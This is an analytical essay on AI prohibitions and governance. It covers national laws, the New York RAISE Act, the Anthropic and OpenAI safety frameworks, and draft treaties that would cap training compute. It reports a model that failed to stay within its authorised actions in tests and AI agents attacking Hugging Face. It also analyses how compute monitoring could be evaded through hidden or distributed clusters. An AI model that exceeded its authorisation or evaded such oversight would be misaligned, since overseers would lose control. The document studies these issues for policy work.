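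They found that about half of use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of capability-based ones, or roughly 45 prohibitions compared with five. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability-based prohibitions, many of them in ethics principles or guidance. Only one prohibition of any kind concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

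Schwab and colleagues' main explanation is that lawmakers prohibit things where they already have a suitable law to amend. A parliament that wants to ban sexual deepfakes can add a clause to its criminal code or online safety law, which police and regulators already enforce. It has no equivalent law on software capabilities.

Bans on AI capabilities also need tests that define what counts as failing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those impose a duty on model developers, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Most provisions that call for a safety test do not define failure. Only two mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which a ban on helping people make weapons would require.

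The twenty jurisdictions also host no frontier developers. Kenya, for example, can prosecute someone in Nairobi for using a chatbot to commit fraud, but it would struggle to make a company in San Francisco retrain the chatbot.

Visible victims probably also help a ban pass. The EU's law against undressing apps came about six months after the complaints about Grok. Nobody can point to victims of an AI-designed pathogen, so campaigners for a capability ban have to persuade legislators with forecasts and test results.

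Part of the gap between uses and capabilities may come from the method. An ordinary law against biological weapons already forbids making one with an AI system's help, but the researchers counted only laws that deal specifically with AI. They also left out national security law, which may contain some rules on dangerous capabilities. They did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random. With only 24 capability-based prohibitions, reclassifying one moves the binding share by about four percentage points. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully account for a gap of 45 to five.

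### The ban New York removed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, even though the United States hosts many of the frontier developers. The bill prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to National Law Review, critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

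The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained the ban, according to Orrick (2026), but she signed on condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and a compulsory annual audit by an outside firm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

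Even under the original ban, a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, perhaps weighing the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions. The ban was therefore not a red line that an inspector could check against a test result. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the lawyer Michael Atleson still called the duty not to deploy an unsafe model "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe its risks. He was right, because a duty not to deploy would have let the state go to court over a dangerous release even if the developer had disclosed everything.

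New York gained some things in exchange. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including models the public never sees, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law also keeps a limited prohibition, which is easy to enforce because it doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a fee.

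Most of the changes bring the law into line with California's Senate Bill 53, which has no deployment ban either. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53 as the successor to SB 1047. Legislators in both states passed a ban on deploying the most dangerous models, and both governors stopped it. The White House was pressing Congress to override state AI laws altogether, which gave states a reason to avoid rules that no other state had.

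Like California, New York will still require large developers to publish their own frameworks for catastrophic risk. California's law also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the state can penalise a company for releasing a kind of model that its framework rules out. The state has much less to enforce if the framework is vague or permissive.

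## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

The frameworks that California and New York now require were originally voluntary. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen developers promised to write similar ones and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) ask each company to publish a safety framework. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the framework must set the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and explain how it will avoid passing them. If safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company must not develop or deploy it.

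Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

The promise covers development as well as release, so it nominally applies to models that a company keeps for its own use, which many laws do not cover. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose two companies find that their models raise a novice's chance of making a nerve agent from 1 to 3 percent. A company that has called any doubling intolerable must stop, while one that has set its limit at a 10 percent chance of success may release its model. Both would have kept the promise. The commitments are also voluntary, so no authority could punish a company for breaking them.

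At the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, none of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted contained a capability threshold.

### How a framework turns a test into a decision

A typical framework specifies a dangerous capability, the tests for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and who decides what happens next. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, covered each of these in detail. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

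Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one tested. One trigger was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. Another was six months of improvements to a model after its main training.

Testers first worked out how an attacker might use the model. They then tested it without its usual refusals, since an attacker might bypass the refusals, or steal the model and remove them. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

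Once a model passed the weapons threshold, Anthropic had to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model, and that criminals, terrorists and corporate spies would struggle to steal its weights. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough, and informed the board before releasing the model.

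If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold. To comply, it built classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to do this work, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

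### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Anthropic described the older version as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of these stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

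| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Carry out the company's own safety plans and publish a risk report every three to six months |
| Delay if safeguards fall short | Required whatever competitors do, unless temporary measures give the same assurance | Required only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
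| What counts as enough | Meeting set standards for security and deployment | For the industry, "a strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Outside review | Company seeks comments from experts | Public review required if a report covers the most capable models and withholds important information |

The new conditions for a delay do not cover the case where a pledge would matter most. Suppose three companies, including Anthropic, are about to finish models that can automate most AI research, and one of the other two has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it does not have a significant lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. Under version 2.2, it would have had to stop if its own safeguards were inadequate.

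Both conditions also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that could help people make biological weapons but lacked this ability would not trigger either condition. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections against weapons misuse that are at least as strong as ASL-3, but it no longer promises to stop if they prove insufficient.

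Under Version 3.0, Anthropic also commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. That is a sensible question for a company to answer publicly, but a limit that a company can exceed when the benefits are large enough is not a red line.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

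Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people, especially as governments were putting competitiveness and growth first.

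Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The argument about competitors is plausible, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason to change how Anthropic judges a threshold than to drop the promise attached to it, because under version 2.2 Anthropic was already supposed to assume the worst when the evidence was unclear.

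The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Anyone who read these warnings had less reason to treat the pledge as a limit or to feel betrayed when it changed.

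Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Its 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is an example of such voluntary caution.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

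OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards are necessary.

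Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety policies of AI companies, immediately criticized the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded extremely high and that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI had a model at the Critical level.

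That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, AFP reported, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers.

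OpenAI did not break its framework by releasing Astra, a Critical model. Reaching the Critical threshold triggers safeguards, so the company could release the model once it judged that the risk was low enough. The table compares the framework's main requirements with what OpenAI did.

| What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Slowed development and strengthened monitoring and containment |
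| Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Restricted the strongest cyber tools and blocked suspected misuse |
| Advice from an internal safety group | Made the final decision itself, with no outside body having to approve it |

The development safeguards began only when a test detected a dangerous capability, so they could not protect the period before the test. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical less than four weeks before it began the release, when much of the work on the model must already have been done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for the slowdown, which included a two-week pause in some training. To cover the period before the test, a company would have to apply the stricter safeguards to any training run that might plausibly produce a Critical model.

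Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the release safeguards to stop malicious users and to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. In exchange for more protection, OpenAI accepted that the safeguards can interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the system flags an action, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a program connected directly to the model will have its task stopped.

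OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for judging the remaining risk "sufficiently" small, but the company still makes that judgement. A regulator could check whether OpenAI had restricted the cyber tools, but it could not tell from the word "sufficiently" whether the acceptable rate of successful misuse was one in a thousand attempts or one in a million.

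A customer's protection also depends on which company's model an attacker uses. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing. A model with Astra's hacking ability would therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, although Anthropic could still restrict it.

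### The release OpenAI called off

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September, said OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The reported problem was Astra's behaviour rather than a new level of capability. A less capable model that ignored its instructions might be safer than Astra, and a more capable one could be too dangerous to release even if it rarely ignored them. Frameworks based mainly on what a model can do may not account for this combination of capability and behaviour, so it matters that executives were willing to act on it.

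The decision is good evidence that a frontier company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons without a law forcing it to, but weaker evidence that companies can be relied on to do so. OpenAI made the decision weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when another accident would have been especially damaging to its reputation. It could also reverse the decision whenever it was satisfied with its own tests, and its competitors did not have to wait.

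### Yellow lines before red ones

The Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI places a yellow line, which calls for stronger safeguards, before its red line. This early warning would have been useful to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether its models were above or below a single threshold, but they showed that the models were getting close. A yellow line lets a company act on such evidence without claiming that disaster is near. It could also have triggered stricter controls on Astra's development before OpenAI had evidence that the model might be Critical.

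Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision for research automation. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic had to aim for stronger security and begin testing for the more dangerous ability to automate research.

But with two lines, someone has to decide what a test result means at two points instead of one. Two lines also do little if the red line is not binding. In the Chinese framework, crossing the red line can lead to restrictions but does not have to, so a developer could continue. The framework uses language closer to prohibition than its American counterparts do, but it raises the same practical question of who may decide that a model goes no further.

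### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies are to supervise themselves more formally. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

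The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor could lose public trust and the president's goodwill, but the accord does not expose it to a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

The accord and the Seoul commitments could strengthen each other. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are meant to set a limit, but nobody is assigned to check it. An outside auditor could do some of that checking, but would need access to unreleased models, freedom to publish disagreements and a standard to audit against. If the standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can report whether the company followed it but cannot make a permissive threshold stricter.

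The list of signatories suggests that the accord requires little restraint in the pace of development. Earlier that month, Trump, Meta and Nvidia's chief executive had all opposed Amodei's call to slow down, and they were unlikely to sign anything they expected to cause a slowdown.

### Models for legislation, or limits that move

Supporters of company frameworks can point to the laws that followed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules on frontier AI. Companies tried out tests, safeguards and reporting before legislators wrote rules on them, which probably made the laws more workable. Legislators could also show that some developers already did what the law would require of everyone.

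However, legislators mainly borrowed the duty to have a framework. California's statute does not forbid companies to release models above Anthropic's weapons threshold. The frameworks have therefore been good prototypes for transparency laws, but legislators have not yet turned them into prohibitions.

The record of revisions supports the critics' fear that companies move their limits when models get close. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, one of the Beijing scientists' red lines, to a checkpoint that prompted more tests, having decided that the abilities it originally described did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring its security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker was more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to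 steal it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

OpenAI also narrowed its framework in April 2025 by removing persuasion, a change that thezvi criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed a different response.

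In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, making it stricter in one way and looser in another. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The May version lowered the required damage to a level comparable to Covid-19 or worse, but it also required that the model be able to replace the scarce expertise of a world-leading specialist. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing such a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

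These changes do not prove bad faith. Anthropic (2026) published the versions and explained what it had changed, and companies need to be able to correct badly drawn thresholds. Anthropic has also added thresholds, including one for AI research in 2024. But the company that decides whether a correction is justified also earns money from the model that the old threshold would have delayed. Even an honest executive will more easily accept the case for a looser threshold in the week before a launch.

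More exact thresholds would reduce this temptation. Jackson and colleagues discuss a method for estimating the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack will exceed a set level of harm, taking into account the defences as well as the model's abilities. A regulator could order an audit or a pause when the estimate passed a fixed value. But there are few past cases, so the estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement, and a company could dispute the inputs instead of the threshold.

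Legislators could also let companies propose their own thresholds but bar them from loosening those thresholds without a regulator's approval. A company would file its framework with the regulator, and any weaker version would apply only to models whose training began after the regulator had approved it. The company could tighten a threshold without approval. The regulator would also need the power to reject the first version, because a company could otherwise choose a weak threshold at the start.

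Changes to a company's voluntary policy do not necessarily change what a state such as California can enforce. Anthropic, for example, uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Its voluntary policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

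## Draft treaties to prohibit superintelligence

Company thresholds leave each developer to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. The widest prohibition yet proposed would take that judgement away from companies by forbidding anyone to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the world had good reason to think it safe. Campaigners have stated the demand in a single sentence, and treaty drafters have tried to turn it into limits that inspectors could check.

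### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025.

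More than 71,000 people had signed the Statement by July 2026. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, though they agree on little else. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released a month before the Statement, had built its coalition by leaving open what to prohibit. The Statement specifies what to prohibit and still drew a wide range of people, perhaps because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and a ban would not take away anything they already use.

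The Statement sets no test for either condition. It does not say who would decide that scientists agree, or whether "public" means voters in the country building the system or everyone it might affect. Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the condition about the public goes further, because the prohibition would stay if every scientist thought a system safe and most people still did not want it.

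### A ceiling on computation

Nobody can test a system for superintelligence until it has been built, and by then it may be too late. Treaty drafters therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which they can measure in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction, chose the same limit for its much longer 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

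| | Miotti's treaty (2023) | MIRI's agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Supervised band | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Nobody may possess or use them | People may keep using them |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | States register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
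| Inspections | States negotiate the rules later | Constant monitoring of registered sites, and inspections of suspected secret ones |
| Research | No separate limits | Limits on research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier |
| Suspected breach | States report it to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action as a last resort |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country gives up or disables its large clusters |

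The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and by MIRI's count 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous abilities, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, since it made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

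Miotti's treaty has two drafting problems that MIRI's avoids. Its ban on possessing models above the ceiling would cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and no government could collect every copy. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that an enormous training run had used hardly any FLOP. MIRI's treaty counts operations in whatever format the chips use, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

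MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for this, so under the draft treaty any unauthorised training beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

### Registering chips and approving training

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. The two are the first members of its Executive Council, and each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work.

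Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site if it was not already at one. The country would then register the location, type and number of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do today.

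A developer planning a training run in the supervised band would show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

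Limits on computation alone would not stop AI progress, because researchers could find ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore restricts research on training general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to penalise people who conducted it. Officials would interview former AI researchers, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

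### How long a hidden cluster would need

Someone with 16 H100s would not have to register them, so the ceilings work only if a cluster of that size takes a long time to reach them. One H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. MIRI assumes that training uses half of this capacity, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time that n chips need to reach a ceiling of C operations is then:

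t = C / (n × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Sixteen chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and adds MIRI's view of how easily governments could find them.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
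| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

MIRI considers two years long enough to make illegal training from scratch impractical. But an unregistered cluster could pass the 10²³ ceiling on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. Further training is the more likely way to cheat, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model. To stretch the ten weeks to two years, the coalition would have to register any cluster with more than 1.6 H100s, including those of many small laboratories and some hobbyists.

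Clusters of about 1,000 chips are another weak point, because governments might fail to detect one and it could cross the training ceiling in 12 days. Crossing the ceiling is still a long way from building superintelligence. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. A secret project could train faster with more chips, but it would then be easier to find.

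Miotti would require every country to have a regularly tested plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the ceiling. In a data centre with 100,000 chips (bottom row), officials would have less than three hours from the start of the run, so they would need monitors already on site and someone with the authority to cut the power.

### What inspectors can check

AI chips are easier to track than most software because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory and use sales records to look for older ones. They can also identify the largest data centres by their size and electricity use.

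Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. MIRI suggests using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could allow a chatbot service while preventing large training runs. Devices built into the chips might eventually report on their use remotely, but MIRI expects secure versions to take another two to five years. Until then, either inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off.

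Training spread over many small sites is harder to detect. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each have slightly more computing power than one cluster of 1,000 chips. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector visiting any one site would see only a legal number.

Research is even harder to monitor, because a new training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. Officials could keep in touch with a group that size, but they would be much less likely to notice a few unknown researchers working on a different approach to AI.

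Checking that existing models are not doing forbidden research is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one, and this problem has grown since MIRI wrote its draft. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. It also warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training, by more invasive means. AI has since taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research, so an agreement signed now would probably need such controls from the start.

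### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological convention. Members of the chemical convention have declared 97 former weapons factories, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

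Part of the reason for the difference is practical. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, so an inspector may find nothing that proves a violation. AI chips are more like chemical factories, since they are expensive, countable and hard to replace, but AI research is closer to biology. Even if states could count chips, they might therefore not be able to enforce a research ban.

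States have sometimes limited only what they could check. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise cover chips and leave out research, but its limits would then become steadily less effective as methods improved.

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them much easier to block. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. MIRI expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well. But satellite pictures might not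 settle what was happening inside a military computing centre, and the two countries would most need an inspection in such a case.

### What happens after a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the country to give up chips or call for sanctions.

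The draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its data centres. They must be proportionate and, except in an emergency, follow attempts at peaceful pressure. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

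Countries outside the agreement could also be targeted, although they never accepted its terms. MIRI cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent, so a country might reasonably doubt that anyone would try it.

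### Would a ban hold, and at what cost?

The main technical threat to a ceiling on training computation is that reaching a given level of ability takes less computation over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount required falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips two years to train today would take them 81 days after two years of progress, and nine days after four. Miotti proposes reviewing the ceilings at least once a year. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower the ceilings immediately for 30 days, and its research limits are meant to slow the trend. But each reduction would require the coalition to search for smaller clusters and eventually to monitor home computers, which MIRI thinks may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. How long the ban could last therefore depends heavily on the research limits, which are the hardest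 part to enforce.

A secret project might also gain from everyone else's restraint, because if other countries stop at the ceiling, it needs to get only slightly past it to take the lead. MIRI replies that cheating would be irrational, because superintelligence would threaten its builders as much as anyone else. This argument persuades only a government that shares MIRI's fears. A government that trusted its engineers to control the system would see an enormous advantage in building it. Even imperfect enforcement would probably slow that government down, though, because without an agreement it could race openly with hundreds of thousands of chips.

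MIRI accepts that a government could abuse central registers of chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison does not address the power the agreement would give the United States and China. The two could amend it by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations, and each could veto a finding that it had broken the rules. India or France would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI under terms that the two leading states could rewrite and could block from being enforced against themselves. Adding countries to the council would make it fairer, but each new member would also have a veto.

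The losses would be large even if everyone complied. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems could improve, but general-purpose AI would largely stop getting better, possibly for decades. MIRI concedes that this would harm industry, financial markets and the American lead, but considers the harm worth accepting to avoid even a 10 percent chance of extinction, which it says many experts consider about right. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 would need much stronger evidence before accepting a halt that long.

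The drafts also differ on how a halt would end. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ceiling once there was "compelling evidence" that the agency could build superintelligence safely. MIRI suggests waiting until the field of safety research has years of demonstrated success and strong controls on misuse are in place. Both conditions are more specific than the Statement's scientific consensus, but they depend on expert judgement rather than on a numerical limit like the ceiling.

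### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang offered an alternative that needs no treaty, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. Because each country expects this, none pushes too far ahead.

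Deterrence is attractive because rivals do not have to trust one another or agree on inspections, though they must be able to see what the others are building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that AI projects must therefore be secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for rival governments to watch them and break in. Developers could make deterrence less stable by protecting their models better, which most safety frameworks call for.

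Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threatened sabotage. They rate both risks as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the ratings for a halt are low partly because they assume countries manage to carry it out.

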